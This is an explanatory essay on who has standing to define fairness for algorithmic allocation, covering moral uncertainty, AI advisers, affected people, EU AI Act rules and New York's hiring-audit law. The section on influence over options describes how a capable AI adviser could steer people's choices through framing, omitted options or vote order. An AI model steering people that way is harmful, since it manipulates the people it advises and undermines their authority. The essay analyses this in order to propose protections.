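On a rival view, fairness is what people could agree to. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. What counts as fair then depends on the objections that the people affected could reasonably raise, so people's judgments are more than evidence of a separate truth about fairness.

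Bentham's Bulldog argues that what people would care about in other circumstances would be easier for an AI to establish, because it can be verified. But it can be verified only once somebody has specified the circumstances, which brings back the problem of choosing an idealisation.

If fairness requires actual agreement, no prediction can replace it, just as an accurate forecast that someone would sign a contract does not bind her to it. If hypothetical agreement is enough, a system could in principle work out the terms, but it would still need to know what each person could object to. People often discover their objections only when they see a proposal. The food charity's volunteer, for example, decided that an organisation's size should not matter while he was writing his own rule.

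Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that there may be no objectively correct way to extend moral ideas to new cases, but that people may still care a great deal that an AI extends them as they would on reflection. Teaching an AI to do this would be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, adds that people might differ in how they would extend their own ideas, so designers would also have to decide whose version of philosophy the AI learns.

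### Acting without knowing which view is right

An agency cannot wait for philosophers to resolve this. It might manage its moral uncertainty by giving each serious theory some probability of being right. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests one way to act on such probabilities, in which ethical principles can take the place of voters and rank the options.

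The nine judges can also represent nine equal shares of probability, so that a theory ranking need first, benefit second and the lottery third has a four-in-nine chance of being right. The agency would then choose need if it followed the most probable theory, benefit if it used the Borda count, and the lottery if it used the runoff. So even after dealing honestly with its uncertainty about fairness, the agency still has to choose a method of aggregation.

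It could instead multiply each theory's chance of being right by how much is at stake under that theory. Suppose the agency gives need a 60 percent chance of being right and benefit 40 percent. Under the need theory, treating Ruth is better by 3 units, and under the benefit theory, treating Omar is better by 5. Ruth then scores 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and Omar scores 0.4 × 5 = 2, so Omar gets the liver. But neither theory specifies how its units compare with the other's. If a unit of need counted for 20 percent more, Ruth would score 2.16 and get the liver.

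In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines values or uncertain considerations, from social aggregation, which combines the views of many people. They find that work on AI alignment tends to use social aggregation to manage moral uncertainty, often without making this explicit. But if 60 percent of the public favours allocating by need, that does not mean need has a 60 percent chance of being the right principle. The majority could be wrong, or could be right for reasons that make the probability much higher.

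Moral uncertainty gives an agency a reason to avoid any rule that is terrible according to a serious theory, even if the rule is best under the most probable theory. In the original nine-judge example, no judge ranks benefit last, which counts in its favour. Uncertainty is also a reason to prefer rules that the agency can undo.

### Letting people adopt what a system proposes

People and the system can share the work of defining fairness. The system estimates the outcomes of each definition, shows what people would gain and lose by moving from one to another, and suggests definitions they had not considered. People then decide which one to adopt. The lung committee worked partly in this way when it compared simulated outcomes before setting the weights.

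Suppose a city has 100 flats for homeless households. A system produces these (invented) estimates:

| Definition | Flats for the most vulnerable fifth of households | Households still housed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest need first | 90 | 60 |
| Greatest benefit first | 30 | 80 |
| Lottery | 20 | 65 |
| Half the flats by need, half by benefit | 60 | 70 |
| Need first, except for households that another service would help as well | 75 | 72 |

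Allocating by benefit instead of need keeps 20 more households housed but gives 60 fewer flats to the most vulnerable, or three fewer for each extra household that stays housed. The system can calculate this rate, but the council must decide whether to accept it. The system's own proposal, in the last row, does better than the even split on both measures, so anyone who cares only about those measures has no reason to prefer the even split. The system has therefore improved the decision without settling the dispute over need and benefit.

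In *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, Tsai and Ku (2024) defend a similar attitude towards superintelligent systems. They argue that people should use their own reason as much as possible and heed what the system tells them whenever they can, rather than defer to it. People who stop making their own judgments may lose *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom.

Carlsmith also thinks engineers should focus on AI systems that follow instructions and strengthen the ways societies already make decisions. Such systems would not need a complete theory of ethics. They could often ask when unsure about a philosophical question.

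The arrangement works only if people can understand the definition they are adopting. A council that approves a neural network because its test results look good has adopted a definition it cannot interpret. DeepMind's researchers showed one way to address this in their shared-pool experiment by imitating a learned rule with a formula they could explain to the players.

### Influence over the options

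Whoever prepares the options can influence which one is chosen. In the original nine-judge example, need wins a plurality vote when all three rules are on the ballot. An adviser can change that result without lying to or persuading any judge, simply by leaving the lottery off the ballot. The lottery's three supporters then move to benefit, which wins by five to four.

When majority preferences form a circle, the order of the votes alone can determine the outcome. In the second version of the example, need beats benefit, benefit beats the lottery and the lottery beats need. If the hospital first compares need with benefit and then puts the winner against the lottery, the lottery wins. If it starts with benefit and the lottery, need wins, and if it starts with the lottery and need, benefit wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the economist Charles Plott analysed the way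 a group's decision depends on the path taken to reach it.

An adviser can also influence the choice through how it presents the options. In the table, the first definition keeps 60 households housed, but the system could equally report that 40 lose their homes. It could also leave out the column on vulnerability. Baum compares a designer's choice of how to measure people's values to a nudge, such as making organ donation the default. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers deliberate attempts to distort the values that a system aggregates. At the extreme, someone could change who makes up the society, through fertility policy or even genocide.

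Carlsmith explains why a highly capable adviser makes the problem worse. It might know that a person will give opposite answers depending on how it presents a question. It then cannot avoid influencing her simply by asking what she wants, because it has to choose how to ask. The AI facilitators in the charity experiment may already have had some influence of this kind.

Human advisers also frame choices. In Amsterdam, officials rather than an AI decided that the Participation Council could influence the inputs to Smart Check but not whether to have a model. Replacing an AI adviser with staff would therefore not stop choices from being framed, although a single AI system that advised many cities could push them all in the same direction.

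A city can take some simple protections. It can publish the list of options and let critics add to it, commission estimates from systems built by rival groups, and repeat the choice with different wording and a different order. If the result changes, the council has not yet settled on a definition. A hospital that tried all three voting orders would discover the circle and see that the order had determined the winner. But these tests catch only the framings that someone thinks to vary, and a system may find others if it is better at predicting people's answers than they are at detecting its influence.

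## Who has the standing to choose the definition

A party has standing if other people ought to recognise its claim to take part in choosing the definition. Whoever prepares a council's options has some influence over how it defines fairness, but influence, skill and power do not by themselves give anyone standing. A surgeon may know better than anyone how long each patient would live with a new liver, but that does not entitle her to decide that years of life are what matters. A company that writes a program settles many questions that nobody authorised it to settle. Leaving aside the AI system itself, seven parties have a serious claim to take part.

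### Developers and the agencies that use their software

A developer's claim rests on practical knowledge. Its engineers know what the data measure, which fairness criteria can be met together and how much each would reduce accuracy. A vendor with hundreds of customers could also spread a good definition quickly. But no patient or tenant appointed the vendor. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that technologists who build a public system lack the authority to set its aims, and that the worst outcome is for them to pick whatever is technically convenient. The manufacturer of the health-care tool came close to this when it measured need by spending. Software needs default settings and somebody has to write them, which is a reason to make developers disclose the defaults and offer alternatives, but it doesn't give the defaults any authority.

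The agency that uses the system has a stronger claim. It is legally responsible for the service, its staff meet the applicants, and its managers can lose their jobs over a bad decision. But its own interests, such as saving money or avoiding embarrassment, weaken that claim. Amsterdam's officials chose a criterion meant to protect applicants, but they also expected the model to save the city money. An agency can reply that any body without a stake in the service would know much less about it, and that publishing its reasons would let outsiders judge whether self-interest had shaped them.

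The political theorist Jon Elster's idea of local justice also supports the agency. In a 1992 book, Elster examined how institutions such as transplant services and draft boards decide who receives a good or bears a burden. As Das summarises it, these institutions develop their own principles instead of applying one general theory, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's. Crews put women and children into lifeboats first, and some universities favour the children of former students. A principle that suits one setting may not suit another, so a country can give livers to the sickest patients and school places to the most gifted children without contradicting itself.

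Local justice describes what institutions do, and an institution can follow a bad principle. Few people outside the favoured families would defend admitting students because their parents attended. Decisions that are each fair can also produce an unfair result together. Suppose a city's housing service, debt-relief fund and training scheme each put parents first. Each rule is easy to defend, but an adult without children comes last in all three, and no single agency is responsible for noticing the combined effect.

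### Experts, legislatures and courts

Technical and ethical experts are worth consulting because they can show that a definition is impossible to meet, rests on a bad argument or will hurt the people it is meant to help. But knowing the consequences of two rules does not settle which consequences are worse. Experts may also choose a metric out of habit. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of existing studies on reducing unfairness in AI rely on a single metric, and that experts sometimes reuse a metric from an earlier evaluation. In Amsterdam, the experts the city consulted approved a project whose first model failed the city's own criterion. Experts can fairly reply that nobody would have measured the failure without them.

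A legislature can claim that voters authorised it, and it can look across agencies, which a housing service cannot do. Critics usually complain that it writes in general terms and leaves the hard decisions to others. American transplant law, for instance, lists the aims of organ allocation but gives them no weights. Legislators could answer that they cannot foresee every case, and that they are good at setting limits and procedures.

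Courts and equality bodies can protect people whom a majority would neglect, and they have to give reasons, but they usually act late and only on the cases that reach them. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes 2025 rulings by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equalities regulator that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. In France, women made up 93 percent of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6 percent of those who saw advertisements for mechanics. Meta, Facebook's owner, said its software simply targeted the people most likely to be interested. The regulators rejected that standard, but only after the campaign group Global Witness had investigated.

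### The people a system affects

People who need the resource or might wrongly lose it have the most at stake. They may also know things that officials don't, such as how frightening an unannounced home visit is. Amsterdam's Participation Council asked whether benefit recipients would gain from the model, which the city's choice of metric did not address.

The main objection to letting affected people choose the definition is that they have a personal stake in the outcome. They also disagree with one another, and it is hard to identify them all. A rule for allocating donor livers, for example, affects patients now on the waiting list, people who will join it next year and those whose doctors never refer them. The best reply to the concern about self-interest is that vendors and agencies have interests too. Self-interest is a reason to hear from several affected groups and not let any one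 of them decide alone, but it does not justify excluding them all.

Another objection is that people without technical training could not choose a definition of fairness. Luo and colleagues tested this with 30 people in Britain who had no training in AI. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a program that displayed a credit-rating model trained on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The participants chose which of 20 features the model should not discriminate on, matched each to a fairness metric and said how much unfairness they would accept. They could describe their own metric or pick from eight that the program explained in plain language with charts and examples.

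The 26 people whose answers the researchers analysed made very different choices from those common among experts. Experts who use this dataset usually examine age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The participants chose about six features on average, and 15 wanted to protect applicants from being judged by whether they had registered a telephone. Nobody chose statistical parity, one of the metrics experts use most. The most popular choice was counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's result stay the same if only one feature, such as age, changes. Twenty of the 26 used different metrics for different features.

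Nine participants said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand. Three mentioned having too much information, and one found it hard to remember all the metrics and compare them at a glance. Ten changed their priorities while working through the tasks. Luo and colleagues still judged from the participants' spoken reasoning that everyone had understood the metrics.

The participants also set strict limits. For counterfactual fairness by age, they accepted an average deviation of 6 percent, compared with the 10 or 20 percent that experts commonly allow. These numbers are hard to interpret because a percentage means different things for different metrics. Participants also did not have to say how many loans or how much accuracy they would give up to narrow a gap, which made strict limits easy to choose. Many described metrics that combined two existing ones. The program could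 not calculate these, so the study does not show whether a lender could meet them.

The researchers left four people out of the analysis because the study was about outcomes. These four thought fairness meant judging applicants by whether they could afford the loan, and they cared about which facts the model used, not about comparing its results across groups. Excluding them was a reasonable way to keep the study coherent, but a lender that did the same would have decided what kind of definition people could give before asking them. The sample was also highly educated, as 29 of the 30 participants had a university degree.

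### What staff found hard at a lending charity

Kiva is an American nonprofit through which members of the public lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Its software recommends loans to lenders, who look at only a few, so places near the top of the page are scarce. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions, held to find out how Kiva could tell whether the recommendations were fair. All nine participants were employees, and no borrowers took part. Some of the employees worked in engineering or system design, and others recruited local lending partners or worked with donors.

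The employees imagined designing search results for a new lender and emails for an existing one. They chose the three factors that mattered most for fairness, weighed them against each other and considered the effect on borrowers, lenders and partners. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another asked how far Kiva should "play God" by telling lenders what was fair instead of letting them choose with filters. Some worried that a clear photograph of a smiling face might attract money for reasons unrelated to need.

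Each workshop agreed on three indicators, such as how often loans near their deadline get funded. None found a way to combine its indicators into an overall judgment, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One employee wasn't sure that comparing how fast two loans were funded measured fairness. Another proposed setting some weights and adjusting them after seeing the results. The participants had worked at or with Kiva for an average of five and a half years, so unfamiliarity with the service does not explain their trouble. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues recommend a set of indicators that staff with different priorities can discuss, and do not expect everyone to agree.

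The workshops also show the limits of asking staff to represent others. Employees tended to understand fairness in terms of the people they worked with most, so the discussions included several viewpoints. But some argued that keeping lenders coming back also helps borrowers, because more loans get funded. Borrowers might agree, or they might object to having to use photographs of themselves to compete for attention.

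### The wider public

The case for letting the public choose is that taxpayers fund many of these services, and almost anyone might one day need a kidney or a home. People who do not yet know whether they will need help have less reason to favour one group of applicants. The objection is that most people know little about any particular service, and a majority may neglect a minority it does not expect to join. In the kidney exchange survey, for example, people ranked drinkers without any medical advice.

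Supporters of public choice can reply that information and discussion can improve people's judgments, and that legal rights can limit what a majority may do. This reply works only if someone other than the majority enforces those rights. The public would also have a smaller role than drafting the definition, since few citizens will study the difference between a false positive rate and a false discovery rate.

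### Reasons for the person who loses

If every party has a claim and none has a decisive one, perhaps the way they decide matters more than who decides. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed this idea in the 1990s while studying how American health insurers limit treatment. Reasonable people accept that an insurer cannot pay for everything, but they disagree about the principles for refusing. Daniels and Sabin asked what would make a refusal legitimate even to a patient who disagreed with it. Their answer, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

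- Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the institution can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

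The health-care tool would have had trouble meeting these requirements. A health system would have had to publish that it measured need by past spending. A fair-minded patient could accept that budgets are limited, but could hardly accept that people need less care because they have received less. She could have appealed with evidence of her illnesses, and a regulator could have asked why the target had not changed. The fault could have been found without outside researchers getting access to the hospital's records.

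The four conditions do not determine which principle to adopt. Need and expected benefit are both relevant reasons for allocating a liver, so two hospitals could meet every condition and still choose differently between Ruth and Omar. That is acceptable if the aim is legitimacy, but it leaves open who makes the choice within each hospital.

Two philosophers of technology make a similar democratic case. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Reuben Binns argues that an organisation using an algorithm should justify its decisions with reasons that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. It should justify the evidence the system relies on as well as the system's aims. A bank, for example, might have to defend treating a mere correlation as grounds for refusing a loan. Pak-Hang Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) starts from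 the conflict between statistical criteria. No system can meet them all, so any choice will disappoint some people, and no one can calculate who those people should be. Wong concludes that the choice is political and uses Daniels and Sabin's conditions to say how institutions should make it.

Public reason is better at ruling definitions out than at picking one. It excludes a rule that favours the vendor's profits or one religion's followers, but not equal false positive rates or equal false discovery rates, since a reasonable person could defend either. Somebody still has to vote or decide after the exchange of reasons. Whoever runs the process may also dismiss inconvenient objections as unreasonable.

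Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reach a related view from the study of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on suitable goals or values. In *A matter of principle?* (2025), they criticise the common proposals that an AI should follow its user's intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless. Both give too little guidance when several parties have conflicting claims, and neither justifies the system's behaviour to the people it affects. A language model that ranks homeless households exactly as an official intends is aligned with the official, but the households have claims on the homes. Gabriel and Keeling would align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, and they expect those principles to differ between settings, which fits well with local justice. However, somebody must first decide which process is fair and who takes part, the same problem that Seth Baum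 identified in learning from the public.

### Whether to define fairness for the algorithm at all

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks that much of this debate is about the wrong question. Even if ProPublica had found equal error rates for Black and White defendants, he argues, people could still dispute whether a court may jail someone for a crime they have not committed. No comparison between groups can settle that dispute.

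The effects of a score also depend on what people do with it. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments for defendants, White defendants benefited more than Black ones because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. The scores were no more biased than judges, and an auditor who examined only the software would have missed the difference in how judges used them. In other cases, the main fault was that people accused of fraud could not see the evidence or appeal, and adjusting the model would not have fixed that.

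Narayanan therefore wants people to design the whole institution, which he calls an algorithmic bureaucracy, including its goals, policies, staff and the ways to challenge it. An agency could ask, for example, whether to spend money on predicting who is neediest or on helping more people with a cruder rule. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank values in the abstract. In Lindblom's view, they learn how much they value speed against accuracy, for instance, by choosing between policies that offer different amounts of each. The lung committee's members likewise settled on weights only after seeing simulated results.

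Narayanan thinks the public should decide what counts as fair through democratic politics, which for him includes public debate as well as elections. In 2016, reporters found that White residents of some American cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Scholars could supply a fairness definition to support almost any view of how much of that gap the company should close. Narayanan also thinks the public will fiercely resist a criterion it dislikes, however good the arguments for it.

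Narayanan's case against studying an algorithm in isolation is convincing, but it broadens the question of standing, because an institution's design involves more choices than a model's. He calls for a process that would state a system's goals explicitly, reflect a compromise between those involved and let the public check the result. Somebody has to run that process, and afterward a program still needs a rule for ranking people. Narayanan also accepts that group comparisons are useful for diagnosis, as ProPublica's were.

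His reliance on politics is risky for disadvantaged groups, especially because, as he notes, redistribution is unpopular in the United States. He answers that advocates should work to change public opinion instead of presenting political choices as technical ones. Changing public opinion may take longer than a patient or tenant can wait, which is one reason to keep some protections in law.

### What European law requires

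The European Union has left much of the choice to the companies that build AI systems. Its AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, credit, education and welfare. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text as amended in 2026, requires providers (those who develop a system or have it developed) to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and their data must be relevant and sufficiently representative.

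Providers must also address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent," which could include a choice such as using spending as a proxy for need. Article 4a separately lets providers process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Without such data, a provider may be unable to check whether its system treats ethnic groups differently.

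Article 10 never uses the word "fair," names no fairness criterion, and sets no limit on the gap between groups. The rules for the systems listed above will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Some agencies that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Commission has asked for comments on a draft template for these assessments (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act encourages these agencies to involve affected groups "where appropriate" but does not always require it.

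### A technical standard for bias

Much of the detail will come from a technical standard, prEN 18283. The European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a "presumption of conformity." Authorities that think the provider has broken the law must then prove it.

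According to Napolitano, the current draft recognises that providers cannot optimise every bias metric at once. It requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set the tolerated error before testing. The provider records all this in a "bias profile." The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends tests of what happens to people afterwards. It therefore regulates how a provider chooses a definition but leaves the choice to the provider.

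Fixing the tolerance in advance is a safeguard because it prevents a company from looking at its results and then declaring them acceptable. But this part of the standard would have changed little in Amsterdam, which had already chosen a metric and given its reasons. Nothing in Napolitano's account suggests that the standard would have required the city to ask benefit recipients whether they agreed.

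DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, says that the document's scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification." A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. Read alone, this wording would let companies define bias as whatever they did not intend. But the scope does not say that other bias is excluded, and Article 10 still applies to illegal discrimination that a provider accepts.

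Members of a joint committee called JTC 21 write prEN 18283. They are experts from industry, academia and society who apply through their national standards bodies. DIN lists the committee's working group on "engineering aspects" as responsible for the document. Commission officials attend meetings as observers but do not draft.

Anyone with relevant expertise can apply to take part, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reports that most experts identified prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. It also doubts that the standards will answer the political questions the Act leaves open. Trade unions have had some access. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* records that the European Trade Union Confederation proposed extra guidance on reducing bias after the committee circulated a working draft in March 2026. In November,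 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The draft opened for public comment in October 2026, so its content may change. Countries had 12 weeks from 30 October 2025 to vote and comment on a related standard on quality management, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and that standard reached the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. If the bias standard takes as long, providers will be able to rely on it from about autumn 2027, only weeks before the rules apply. As a fallback, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself in certain circumstances, according to European Commission's *Article 41*.

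### New York City's published ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

The city's rules require the auditor to calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio for each category. The selection rate is the share of its candidates whom the tool selects. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.80. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scores above the median.

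The auditor must make the comparison by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Comparing only by sex and by race can miss large disparities. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool selects 10 Black women, 30 Black men, 30 White women and 10 White men. It selects 20 percent of women, of men, of Black candidates and of White candidates, so every ratio by sex or race is 1. But the ratio for Black women compared with Black men is 0.33.

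The impact ratio measures statistical parity, which none of Luo and colleagues' participants chose. It does not show whether the tool selects good workers, since a program that picked candidates at random would, on average, score close to 1. Narayanan complains that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits while avoiding independent tests of whether the products work, and a law that requires only this ratio does nothing to discourage this practice.

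The city also set no minimum ratio. American federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, but under Local Law 144 an employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published figure may help someone bring a case.

| | EU: Article 10 with the draft standard | New York City: Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
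| Who chooses the metric | The provider, with reasons | The city |
| Who sets the acceptable gap | The provider, before testing | Nobody |
| Who tests the system | Usually the provider | An independent auditor |
| Who sees the result | The authorities | The public |

Europe requires a reasoned choice of metric, but Napolitano objects that a rejected applicant there has no right to know which metric the provider chose or how much bias it considered acceptable. A candidate in New York can look up the ratio, but nobody has to explain why it is the right measure or why a low one is tolerable. A city could require both a reasoned choice of metric and publication of the results.

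### Five rights within one decision

The question of who should define fairness seems to need a single answer because "defining" covers several rights that different people can hold. This is one way to divide them in a city's housing service:

| Right | What it allows | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| To propose | Add a definition to the options | Anyone, including homeless people, caseworkers and the vendor |
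| To decide | Adopt one of the options | The elected council |
| To veto | Block an option on stated grounds | A court, or a panel of homeless people |
| To contest | Challenge the definition or its use in a particular case, and get an answer | Any applicant |
| To revise | Change the definition later | The council, on a fixed date or when monitoring reveals a fault |

Developers should be able to propose definitions of fairness because of their knowledge, and an AI system should be able to because it can find options that people had missed. Neither reason justifies letting the developer or the system decide, because deciding requires authority over people who disagree, which an elected council has and a vendor doesn't. Applicants risk being harmed, so they have a strong claim to contest a decision and a reasonable claim to block some definitions.

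A veto needs limits, because blocking every option leaves the existing arrangement in place. The previous section's invented estimates for 100 flats show how this can happen. Suppose one panel may block any definition that gives fewer than 60 flats to the most vulnerable fifth of households, and another may block any that keeps fewer than 70 households housed for two years. Only the system's own proposal and the definition that allocates half by need and half by benefit meet both minimums. If the panels raise their minimums to 80 and 75, no definition meets both, so the current rules stay in place and the people who benefit from them don't have to defend them.

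An applicant may contest a decision because the system recorded her age wrongly, or contest the definition of fairness because it counts age at all. An appeals officer can correct the record but usually can't change the definition, so objections to the definition need to reach whoever can revise it. Ragnedda and Ruiu add that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it, as well as report harm afterwards. An appeals process cannot replace this right to propose objectives.

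The right to revise is the easiest to give away by accident. The council may adopt a definition after months of debate, and the vendor may then replace the model in a routine update. As the St. Louis test showed, switching language models can reverse which households come first, even with the same prompt. To keep the right to revise, the council could require the vendor by contract to rerun an agreed set of cases before every update and get the council's approval if the ranking changes.
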